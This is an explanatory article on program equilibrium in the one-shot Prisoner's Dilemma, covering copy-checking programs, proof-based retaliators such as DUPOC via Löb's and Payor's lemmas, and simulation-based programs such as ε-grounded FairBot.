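# Proof-Based and Simulation-Based Programs as Means of Retaliation

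## Programs that read each other's code and punish

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the source code of the others and then acts for its player. This lets a program contain a threat such as "I defect unless you cooperate with me" and carry it out in the same round. The quality of the threat depends on how the program predicts its opponent's action. The two main ways are to search for a mathematical proof about the opponent's code and to run that code.

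The usual base for such games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. Caspar Oesterheld, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a handy version to his interviewer, Daniel Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. A player who defects adds 1 to their own payoff, and a player who cooperates adds 3 to the other's. With the row player's payoff first, that gives:

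| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are additive. Each player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if they themselves defect. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses, are not additive, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The additive version makes retaliation easier to think about because a player always gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 if the other stops cooperating.

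Players who meet repeatedly can threaten each other with that payoff of 3 by playing a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects and then punishes. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium* that this seems impossible in a game played once. Each player has to commit to one action, but would like that commitment to depend on the other's.

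### Program equilibrium and the program that checks for copies

Programs that read each other's code let each player's action depend on the other's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file, which other programs can read. Suppose the players submit programs π₁ and π₂. Player 1's action is whatever π₁ outputs when it receives the text of π₂, and player 2's action is whatever π₂ outputs when it receives the text of π₁. The payoff table then determines what each player receives. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

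The definition needs every program to produce an answer. Tennenholtz secured this with a toy programming language that has no loops, while Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only programs that halt against one another. Duclaux and colleagues also show that the old equilibrium survives: two programs that defect whatever they read are in program equilibrium. But now there are others beside it. The simplest uses this program, which later writers call CliqueBot:

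```
if opponent's code = my code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If player 2 submits any other program, the texts differ, so player 1's program defects. Player 2 then earns 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3.

Several people found this independently. R. Preston McAfee had the result in an unpublished article of 1984, and Howard learned of it only as *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) was about to go to print. Ariel Rubinstein took up the setting in 1998, and Tennenholtz named it and proved a general theorem about it in 2004. Howard spent some effort showing that the program can exist, because a text that contains a full copy of itself would seem to have to be longer than itself. The solution is to store half of the program as quoted data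 and have the program check that the opponent's text consists of that half followed by the same half in quotation marks.

Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of the program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each copy scores 13 points and each defector scores 9.

### The folk theorem, and why punishment does the work

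Tennenholtz proved that the same device works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can get it by each choosing an action, possibly at random and independently of one another. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player replies as well as possible:

v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over player i's actions of u_i)

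In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect and the best reply to defection earns 1. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can yield a set of payoffs exactly when they are feasible and give every player at least their threat point. Economists call such results folk theorems, after the similar theorems for repeated games.

The proof uses a longer version of the copy-checking program. All players submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the intended outcome and, for each player i, the actions by which the others hold i to the threat point. When the program runs, it compares the other players' texts with its own. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the intended outcome. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing i. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most their threat-point payoff,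 which is no more than they would get from the intended outcome.

Unequal outcomes can also pass this test. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, their expected payoffs are 1.5 and 3.5. Both exceed the punishment payoff of 1, so a pair of programs can sustain this outcome. Player 1 does better than under punishment as long as player 2 cooperates more than a third of the time.

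In all these equilibria, the threat of punishment keeps players from deviating, although no one is actually punished. If the last line of CliqueBot's code were changed from "defect" to "cooperate", it would cooperate with everyone, and the other player could earn 4 by defecting. From here on, a program is said to retaliate when it plays a harmful action because the opponent failed its test. A familiar doubt about threats, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, is why anybody should expect a player to carry out a conditional intention when there is some benefit in ignoring it. Code removes this doubt because the player cannot reconsider after submitting the program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, retaliating by defecting also adds 1 to the punisher's own payoff. In other games, retaliation may lower the punisher's payoff, and Tennenholtz's theorem sets no limit on how much.

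### Text is the wrong thing to test

CliqueBot is still a poor retaliator, because it defects over trivial differences in code. Howard already saw that adding a few spaces to one line produces a new type of program, which no longer cooperates with the old type. In Oesterheld's example, two players have the same idea but word it differently. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Their programs defect against each other, and each player gets 1.

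Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot a poor citizen for this reason, but grants that nobody can exploit it, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its only mistakes are defections against programs that would have cooperated, and these undo much of the deterrence. CliqueBot treats a program that always cooperates exactly as it treats one that always defects, so a player who cannot reproduce its exact text has no reason to cooperate.

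Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text. Oesterheld worries about programs that different people write at different times and that do more than play this one game. Looser comparisons of text don't obviously help. As Oesterheld recalls, many entries in an early tournament searched the opponent's code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

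A retaliator therefore has to test its opponent's behaviour. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike on every input, as van der Hoek and colleagues note, but it is enough to test how the opponent acts against the retaliator itself.

### The regress of mutual simulation

The obvious way for a program to predict its opponent's move is to run the opponent's code with its own code as the input. Howard considered this method and found that it fails when both programs use it. If A and B are two such programs, A runs B on A's code, B then runs A on B's code, and that inner copy of A runs B again. The simulations nest without end, so neither program ever returns an answer.

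A cap on computing time stops the regress but does not get the players to cooperate. Howard describes a program that simulates its opponent for up to N steps, copies the predicted action if the simulation finishes, and defects otherwise. When two copies with the same N meet, each needs more than N steps to simulate the other, so both run out of time and defect. A program with a much larger N can predict one with a smaller N, but for any N there is a program with a larger one.

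Researchers have found two better ways to avoid an endless chain of simulations. A program can search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains how two such programs can each prove that the other will cooperate. Alternatively, a program can simulate the opponent on most calls but act without simulating on a small random share of them, so the chain ends with probability 1.

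### What a proof about a program is

A formal system has a language with an exact grammar, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new lines from earlier ones. A proof in such a system is a finite string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and its length is the number of symbols. A simple program called a proof checker can determine whether a string proves a given statement. The standard system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms concern the whole numbers. Its statements can also describe programs, because a program's text and the steps of its run can be encoded as numbers. For example, "B outputs *cooperate* when it receives the text of A" becomes a statement of arithmetic.

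The proof search can be very crude. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) have their programs go through all strings up to some length k in alphabetical order and pass each one to a proof checker. They illustrate the role of k with an opponent that ignores its input and defects. Anyone who reads its code can see that it defects, but a search with k = 10 finds no proof because none fits into ten characters. A limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, is more than enough.

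Duclaux and colleagues therefore stress that failing to find a proof does not prove the opposite. A successful search settles the matter, provided that the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Duclaux and colleagues also note that a finished simulation is itself a concrete proof of what the simulated program does. Proofs in general can take less computation, since they can establish what a program will do without stepping through the whole run.

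### What makes a good retaliator

The trigger matters most, because a program can punish only what its test detects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change their program's behavior in any way without changing anything the opponent's program observes, then program equilibrium (with no randomizing over programs) yields only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is black-box testing, where a program that an opponent tests on certain inputs can misbehave on all the others.

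A test also takes time to run, and a program that must answer before the test finishes has to fall back on a default. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opaque program, such as a large neural network, so a proof-based test may not work against one.

A threat deters only a player who can tell that it exists, so it matters whether the threatened player can work out from the retaliator's code that defection would bring punishment.

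Oesterheld discussed with Filan whether one should always defect against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, or defect only a little. He thinks game theory leaves the answer unclear. In the payoffs above, losing the other's cooperation entirely lowers a player's payoff by 3, while defecting raises it by 1. Full retaliation is therefore more severe than necessary for deterrence, and a test that could support a lighter response would waste less.

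Finally, if accidents can flip the action a program has chosen, a retaliator will sometimes punish an opponent whose code called for cooperation, and the opponent may then retaliate.

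## Programs that defect unless they can prove cooperation

A program that searches for proofs can carry the threat "I defect unless you cooperate with me" almost word for word. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Other writers call it FairBot or DupocBot. Its one setting is the proof budget k, the greatest length of proof it considers:

```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's code:
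    go through all proofs of up to k symbols
    if one of them proves "the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The statement to be proved mentions DUPOC(k), so the program needs a copy of its own text. It gets one through Howard's trick of storing part of the program as quoted data.

If the opponent always cooperates, the statement is true, but its proof still has to fit into the budget k. Duclaux and colleagues show that it does when k is large enough. A general proof that this opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k) for every k has some fixed length N. Applying it to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write k, and their number grows like the logarithm of k. Once k exceeds N plus this addition, DUPOC cooperates and both players earn 3. With a smaller k, DUPOC defects even though the opponent cooperates. The argument shows that N exists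 but doesn't give its value.

If the opponent always defects, the statement is false, so a sound system has no proof of it and the search fails for every k. DUPOC defects, and both players earn 1.

For large k, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other one does, and both outcomes look consistent. If there is no proof, both searches fail and both copies defect. If there is a proof, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes the proof correct. Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and after five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% of them wrongly guessed defection. The usual reasoning for defection is that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof that the other copy finds a proof that the first copy finds a proof, and so on without end.

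### Löb's theorem

To see why, it is easier to start with a DUPOC that has no limit on proof length. Write □P for the statement "there is a proof of P in Peano arithmetic". This is itself a statement of arithmetic, because numbers can encode proofs. Write ⊢ P if Peano arithmetic does prove P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Peano arithmetic proves the condition □P → P only for those P that it can prove anyway, even though "if P is provable, then P is true" seems as if it should hold for every P. For example, if P is 0 = 1, the condition is equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic could prove that, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. So if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

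Now let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC".

1. ⊢ □P → P. This follows from the definition of DUPOC: if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, it finds the proof and cooperates.
2. ⊢ P, by Löb's theorem.
3. The proof of P therefore exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The same argument doesn't work for defection. A proof that DUPOC defects triggers nothing in its code, so "if it is provable that DUPOC defects, then DUPOC defects" doesn't follow from its definition.

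Barasz and colleagues also give a version for two programs with different texts. Let A be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B be "program 2 cooperates with program 1".

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

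Cooperation here doesn't depend on the exact source code of either program. Two people who have never spoken can write DUPOC in different programming languages and their programs will still cooperate, whereas two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their code differs by a single space. The programs don't even need the same formal system, as long as everything provable in some suitable common system is provable in both. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for proofs in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, paired with one that assumes Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. In a workshop version of the work, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) stress that these programs need no prior coordination, while earlier constructions needed identical or nearly identical programs.

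The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless nesting by using three facts about provability and a sentence that refers to itself. The first fact, necessitation, is that if ⊢ X, then ⊢ □X. The second, distributivity, is that ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). The third, internal necessitation, is that ⊢ □X → □□X, meaning that Peano arithmetic can check its own proofs. The self-referential sentence, Ψ, means "if this sentence is provable, then P".

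```
1. ⊢ □P → P               assumption
2. ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P)         construction of Ψ
3. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P)      from 2, by necessitation and distributivity
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ             internal necessitation
5. ⊢ □Ψ → □P              from 3 and 4
6. ⊢ □Ψ → P               from 5 and 1
7. ⊢ Ψ                    from 6 and 2
8. ⊢ □Ψ                   from 7, by necessitation
9. ⊢ P                    from 8 and 6
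```

The proof has only nine lines, each of them finite. It refers to itself through Ψ, so it never has to contain a copy of itself.

### Working out a match stage by stage

Barasz and colleagues generalize DUPOC to a class of programs they call modal agents. A modal agent's choice is a formula built from □ and the ordinary logical connectives, in which every mention of the opponent's action is inside a □. DUPOC, for example, cooperates if and only if □(the opponent cooperates with it). A formula may also mention how the opponent acts against simpler modal agents. PrudentBot cooperates if and only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas alone determine how two modal agents act against each other. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can act differently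 against two programs that behave the same but have different texts.

The standard semantics of provability logic gives a mechanical way to find the outcome from two formulas. The method goes through stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. At stage 0, every statement of the form □X counts as true. At each later stage, □X counts as true if X held at all earlier stages. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value of a program's formula is its action.

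Stage 0 represents the possibility that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case everything is provable. Peano arithmetic cannot rule this out, so it proves exactly those statements about such matches that hold at every stage, including stage 0. PA+1 proves those that hold from stage 1 onwards. The true statements are those that hold from some stage onwards.

The table below gives three matches, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

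| Opponent of DUPOC | Program | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another DUPOC | DUPOC | C | C | C | C | C |
| | Opponent | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defects | DUPOC | C | D | D | D | D |
| | Opponent | D | D | D | D | D |
| Defects if it can prove that DUPOC cooperates | DUPOC | C | D | D | D | D |
| | Opponent | D | D | C | C | C |

When two DUPOCs play each other, both formulas are true at stage 0 because everything counts as provable there. At stage 1 each program cooperates because the other did at stage 0, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage.

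Against a defector, DUPOC also cooperates at stage 0. But the defector defected at stage 0, so from stage 1 onwards "it is provable that the opponent cooperates" is false, and DUPOC defects. Because DUPOC does not defect at stage 0, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that DUPOC punishes a defector, although PA+1 can. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes it as surprising that proving such an obvious defection requires a consistency assumption.

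The last opponent in the table tries to exploit DUPOC. It defects if it finds a proof that DUPOC cooperates with it, and otherwise it cooperates. It defects at stage 0, and also at stage 1 because DUPOC cooperated at stage 0. At stage 2 it switches to cooperation because DUPOC defected at stage 1. DUPOC keeps defecting because the opponent did not cooperate at every earlier stage. The opponent therefore ends up cooperating while DUPOC defects, so it earns 0 and DUPOC earns 4.

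Here DUPOC defects against an opponent that cooperates. The opponent cooperates only because its own search fails, and Peano arithmetic never proves that a search with no length limit fails. Such a proof would show that some statement is unprovable, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### Finite proof budgets

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths, which appeared in a logic journal in 2019. Write □ₖP for "there is a proof of P with at most k symbols", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem is:

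Suppose that, for some k₁, ⊢ (for all k > k₁) □_f(k) p[k] → p[k], where f is a computable increasing function that grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then there is a k₂ such that ⊢ (for all k > k₂) p[k].

The condition on f is needed because a proof about the number k has to contain k, which takes about log k symbols to write. For DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. The other condition again follows from the definition of DUPOC, because the program cooperates if p[k] has a proof of up to k symbols. So two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold, since the proof they need grows much more slowly than k and eventually fits into the budget.

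Howard's capped simulators run out of time against a copy however high the cap is, but a proof about a search does not have to repeat the search. Critch proved that his versions of the program still cooperate when their budgets differ, as long as both budgets exceed a threshold, so two players need not agree on a budget beforehand.

Critch's theorem rests on some assumptions about how efficient the proof system is. The most delicate concerns internal necessitation. If a statement has a proof of a certain length, the system must also be able to prove that this proof exists. Critch and colleagues assumed that the number of symbols this second proof needs grows in proportion to the length of the first. The system can be any extension of Peano arithmetic that meets a list of such conditions.

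Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in November 2026. They used Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one stands for 0 and the other for 1. They proved that in this system the work of checking a proof internally is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. This is far worse than proportional growth, but it is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of log k, and even the sixteenth power of such a length is tiny next to a large k.

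They also wrote out the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long, including 96,000 for the bound on internal checking. DUPOC's cooperation with itself is now a theorem about a fully specified system, but nobody has computed how large k must be for it to hold.

### Punishment as the default

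No opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while DUPOC cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and because the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate.

This holds for every budget k, including budgets too small for DUPOC to cooperate with anyone. The argument depends on the soundness of Peano arithmetic, which has to be assumed because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness. If a bug in the proof checker let through a false statement, an opponent could exploit the bug to defect without punishment.

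Two DUPOCs with large budgets are therefore in program equilibrium. Each player earns 3 and cannot gain by switching programs. A player who switches to a program that defects against DUPOC earns 1, because DUPOC also defects, and one who switches to a program that cooperates earns at most 3.

DUPOC is an unusual means of retaliation because it never checks whether its opponent defects. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates and defects if it finds none. An opponent therefore gains nothing by hiding its intentions. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC rewards only "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its budget. If an opponent's code is too tangled for DUPOC to find a proof, DUPOC defects even if the opponent would have cooperated. CUPOD, which defects only if it finds a proof of defection, would cooperate with such an opponent.

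DUPOC sometimes punishes a cooperator but never cooperates with a defector. Some of these mistakes happen only because the cooperator's code is long or messy, and a larger budget can fix them. Others may be harder to remove because proving cooperation requires proving that a search fails. When the search is finite, such a proof exists, since one can check every string up to the length limit, but it may be longer than DUPOC's budget allows.

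Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search with budget k fails sometimes takes more than k symbols. Their example is a program that searches for a proof, within k symbols, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So it defects, and the statement "it defects against itself" is true but has no proof within k symbols. A proof that the search fails would also prove this statement, so it too must be longer than k symbols.

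DUPOC(k) may defect even against quite harmless opponents. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs cooperates with everybody except a single program, which it recognizes using a proof search with budget k. Against DUPOC(k) that search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) would need a proof, within its own budget k, that a search with budget k fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open problem about how long a proof of consistency up to a given length has to be. If it exists, both programs cooperate, and otherwise DUPOC(k) defects against a cooperator.

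Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes between eight programs, including DUPOC, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program called TitForTatBot. These three earn the same as long as they meet only each other.

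Several of the eight programs can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but none earns more against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC itself does. When players may randomize over programs, both submit DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium for this set, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. Eight programs is a small set, though, and its composition affects these results. With ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

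Barasz and colleagues, by contrast, think DUPOC is too kind, because it cooperates with unconditional cooperators when it could earn 4 by defecting. They propose PrudentBot, which defects against such players. The difference hardly matters for deterrence, since a player who cooperates regardless doesn't need to be deterred.

### Proving a conditional instead

DUPOC requires a proof that the opponent cooperates. A program that Critch and colleagues call CIMCIC instead requires a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent cooperates. No opponent can exploit CIMCIC either, because when it cooperates, it has proved this conditional and the "if" part is true, so the opponent cooperates as well.

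Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other for large k, although each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. A proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into a proof that if one cooperates, so does the other, and finding that proof makes both programs cooperate. Mutual cooperation is again true if it is provable, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies, this time with f(k) equal to half of k to leave room for the extra lines. By the same argument, CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

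James Payor found a way to reach such cooperation without Löb's theorem. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it for a group of any size. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", in the narrow sense that if it provably will cooperate, then it does. Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In Critch's reading, a group that cooperates whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness will in fact cooperate. The proof has six lines:

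```
1. ⊢ x → (□x → x)         true whatever x is
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x)       from 1, by necessitation and distributivity
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x        assumption
4. ⊢ □x → x               from 2 and 3
5. ⊢ □(□x → x)            from 4, by necessitation
6. ⊢ x                    from 5 and 3
```

Line 4 is the condition of Löb's theorem, so one could finish the proof by applying that theorem. Payor's proof instead uses the assumption a second time, and so needs neither the self-referential sentence Ψ nor internal necessitation.

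To use the lemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if it can prove □x → x. Since all of them then cooperate whenever that proof exists, the assumption in line 3 holds. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the post that introduced this method, works it out for three programs and puts the logic at about 6 lines, compared with about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem. The lemma also holds more widely because its proof relies on fewer principles. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that it is valid in every normal modal logic, the broad family to which provability logic belongs, while Löb's theorem fails in some theories that assign probabilities to statements about themselves. The method was less developed for programs with finite budgets. In the discussion of the 2023 post, Critch offered only a conjecture about proof lengths.

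With two players, the natural program of this sort cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, explains why "provably" helps. If the opponent is DUPOC, the conditional follows immediately from the opponent's definition. Without that word, one must first show that one's own program cooperates only for reasons the opponent can verify.

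Without length limits, this program is equivalent to DUPOC. Let A be "the program cooperates" and B "its opponent cooperates", so that A ↔ □(□A → B). If □B holds, then □(□A → B) also holds, because a proof of B is enough to prove any conditional that ends in B. So □B implies A. In the other direction, A is equivalent to a statement about what is provable, so A implies □A by internal necessitation, and □A implies □□A. By distributivity, A also implies □□A → □B, so A implies □B. Hence A ↔ □B, which is DUPOC's formula. Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof that the threat works, but doesn't change the threat.

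*Is there only one FairBot* (2026) asks whether every modal agent that cooperates with itself, cannot be exploited and tests its opponent only against itself is DUPOC. A reply to the post gives a counterexample, a program that cooperates if and only if □□B, that is, if it can prove that there is a proof of the opponent's cooperation. Against an unconditional defector, this program cooperates at stages 0 and 1 and defects from stage 2 on. It does punish defectors, but PA+1 cannot prove that it does, though it can prove this of DUPOC.

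## Programs that simulate the opponent and copy it

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, as long as something keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed tossing a biased coin before each simulation. His program is the ε-grounded FairBot, or εGFB:

```
εGFB, given the opponent's code:
    with probability ε:
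        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's code with εGFB as its opponent
        play whatever move comes out
```

The grounding probability ε is a small number such as 0.1. The program carries the same threat as DUPOC, but it predicts the opponent's move by simulating the opponent instead of by finding a proof.

In 2013 a commenter on a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong had already posted the same program under the name MimicBot. The researcher Jessica Taylor later described NicerBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. NicerBot gets the opponent's probability from a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device.

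Against a program that always cooperates, both branches of εGFB lead to cooperation, and each player earns 3.

Against a program that always defects, εGFB cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector earns 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, or 1 + 3ε on average, while εGFB averages 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the defector averages 1.3 and εGFB averages 0.9.

When two copies A and B meet, A usually runs B, which usually runs A, and so on. Suppose the first three coin tosses in A's chain lead to simulations and the fourth does not. A has then run B, which has run A, which has run B, and this innermost B cooperates without running anything. Each program in the chain copies that move, so A cooperates. B starts its own chain, probably of a different length, which also ends in cooperation. With ε = 0.1, a chain contains nine simulations on average and has about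 a 0.5% chance of exceeding fifty. The code contains no instruction to defect, so two copies never have a defection to copy.

Filan found it sad that εGFB cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since it could earn 4 by defecting. Oesterheld answered that such a program may be part of a cleverer scheme. For example, a player might draw a program at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. The second program then punishes anyone who exploits the first. The scheme resembles εGFB, except that the player makes the random choice before the game, while εGFB makes it during the game.

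εGFB and DUPOC also cooperate with each other, although they predict each other by very different means. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves this with Löb's theorem. Let P be "εGFB cooperates with DUPOC". If P is provable, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, so does εGFB, because both of its branches then lead to cooperation. So ⊢ □P → P, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ P. DUPOC finds this proof, and both programs cooperate.

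CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because "if CIMCIC cooperates, εGFB cooperates" follows directly from εGFB's code. PrudentBot's test is harder to pass, because it also requires the opponent to defect against an unconditional defector, and εGFB cooperates with that defector with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore loosens the test, so that the opponent only has to provably defect against the defector with some minimum probability. PrudentBot and εGFB then cooperate if that minimum is at most 1 − ε.

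### When the threat deters

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q when it plays against εGFB. A simulated run of the opponent has the same input as the real one, so it also produces cooperation with probability q. εGFB therefore cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)q

The opponent receives 3 when εGFB cooperates and 1 when it defects itself. On average it earns

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q) = 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε)

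If ε is below 2/3, the factor 2 − 3ε is positive, so the opponent earns most by always cooperating. With ε = 0.1, an opponent earns 1.3 by always defecting, 2.15 by cooperating half the time and 3 by always cooperating. At ε = 2/3 it earns 3 whatever it does, and above 2/3 it earns most by always defecting.

The bound on ε ensures that the expected loss from defecting exceeds the gain. Defecting always gains 1 and loses 3 with probability 1 − ε, so 3(1 − ε) must be greater than 1. Oesterheld's equilibrium result allows the players to use different values of ε up to 2/3, and one of them may even use zero, because the other's coin tosses are enough to end the chain of simulations.

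The bound on ε depends on the payoffs. With the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects only occasionally mostly does so while εGFB is cooperating, and gains 2, because the opponent's real move and its simulated move come from separate runs. For the same reason, εGFB mostly punishes this player while the player is cooperating, and the player loses 3. Deterring this player requires 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, so ε can be at most 1/3. A player who always defects is easier to deter, since it earns 1 + 4ε, which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 1/2.

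All of this assumes that the opponent cannot tell a simulated run from the real one. If it could measure, say, how deeply its run is nested inside other programs, it could cooperate in simulations and defect in the game. It cannot tell from the code it is given, because εGFB always runs the opponent on εGFB's own text. Testing the opponent on some other program is less safe. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that avoids nested simulations by running its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and cooperating if the opponent does. An exploiter can defeat this program by cooperating only with programs that never look at their opponent. It then cooperates in the test and defects in the real game.

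*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* uses the name NicerBot for a different program, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than the one it expects from its opponent. This program is not a best response to itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε already gets full cooperation, so it can defect the rest of the time without reducing that cooperation and earn 3 + ε. εGFB can't be exploited this way, because it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, which reaches 1 only when q = 1.

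### A repeated game inside a single move

Oesterheld compares εGFB to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost program in a chain of simulations plays the first round, since it moves without simulating anything. The program that simulated it plays the second round, and so on outwards to the real move, which is the last round. The chain corresponds to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε and so lasts 1/ε rounds on average.

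The payoffs match as well. With ε = 0.1, the repeated game lasts ten rounds on average. Against tit for tat, an unconditional defector earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13, or 1.3 per round. Tit for tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 0.9 per round. These per-round payoffs are the same as those an unconditional defector and εGFB get in the program game.

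Oesterheld extends this to other two-player games. Take any strategy π that consists of an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. The corresponding program, an ε-grounded π-bot, is:

```
with probability ε:
    play the opening move of π
otherwise:
    run the opponent's code with this program as its opponent
    play the reply of π to the move that comes out
```

He proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. Tit for tat loses 4 to a constant defector in the first round and nothing afterwards, or 0.4 per round over ten rounds. εGFB loses the same 0.4 in its single move. The same method also turns strategies that punish more mildly than tit for tat into programs.

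An ε-grounded π-bot sees only the opponent's last move, which it gets from a single simulation, so it cannot use some well-known forms of retaliation. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection by the opponent, needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs to know its own last move as well as the opponent's.

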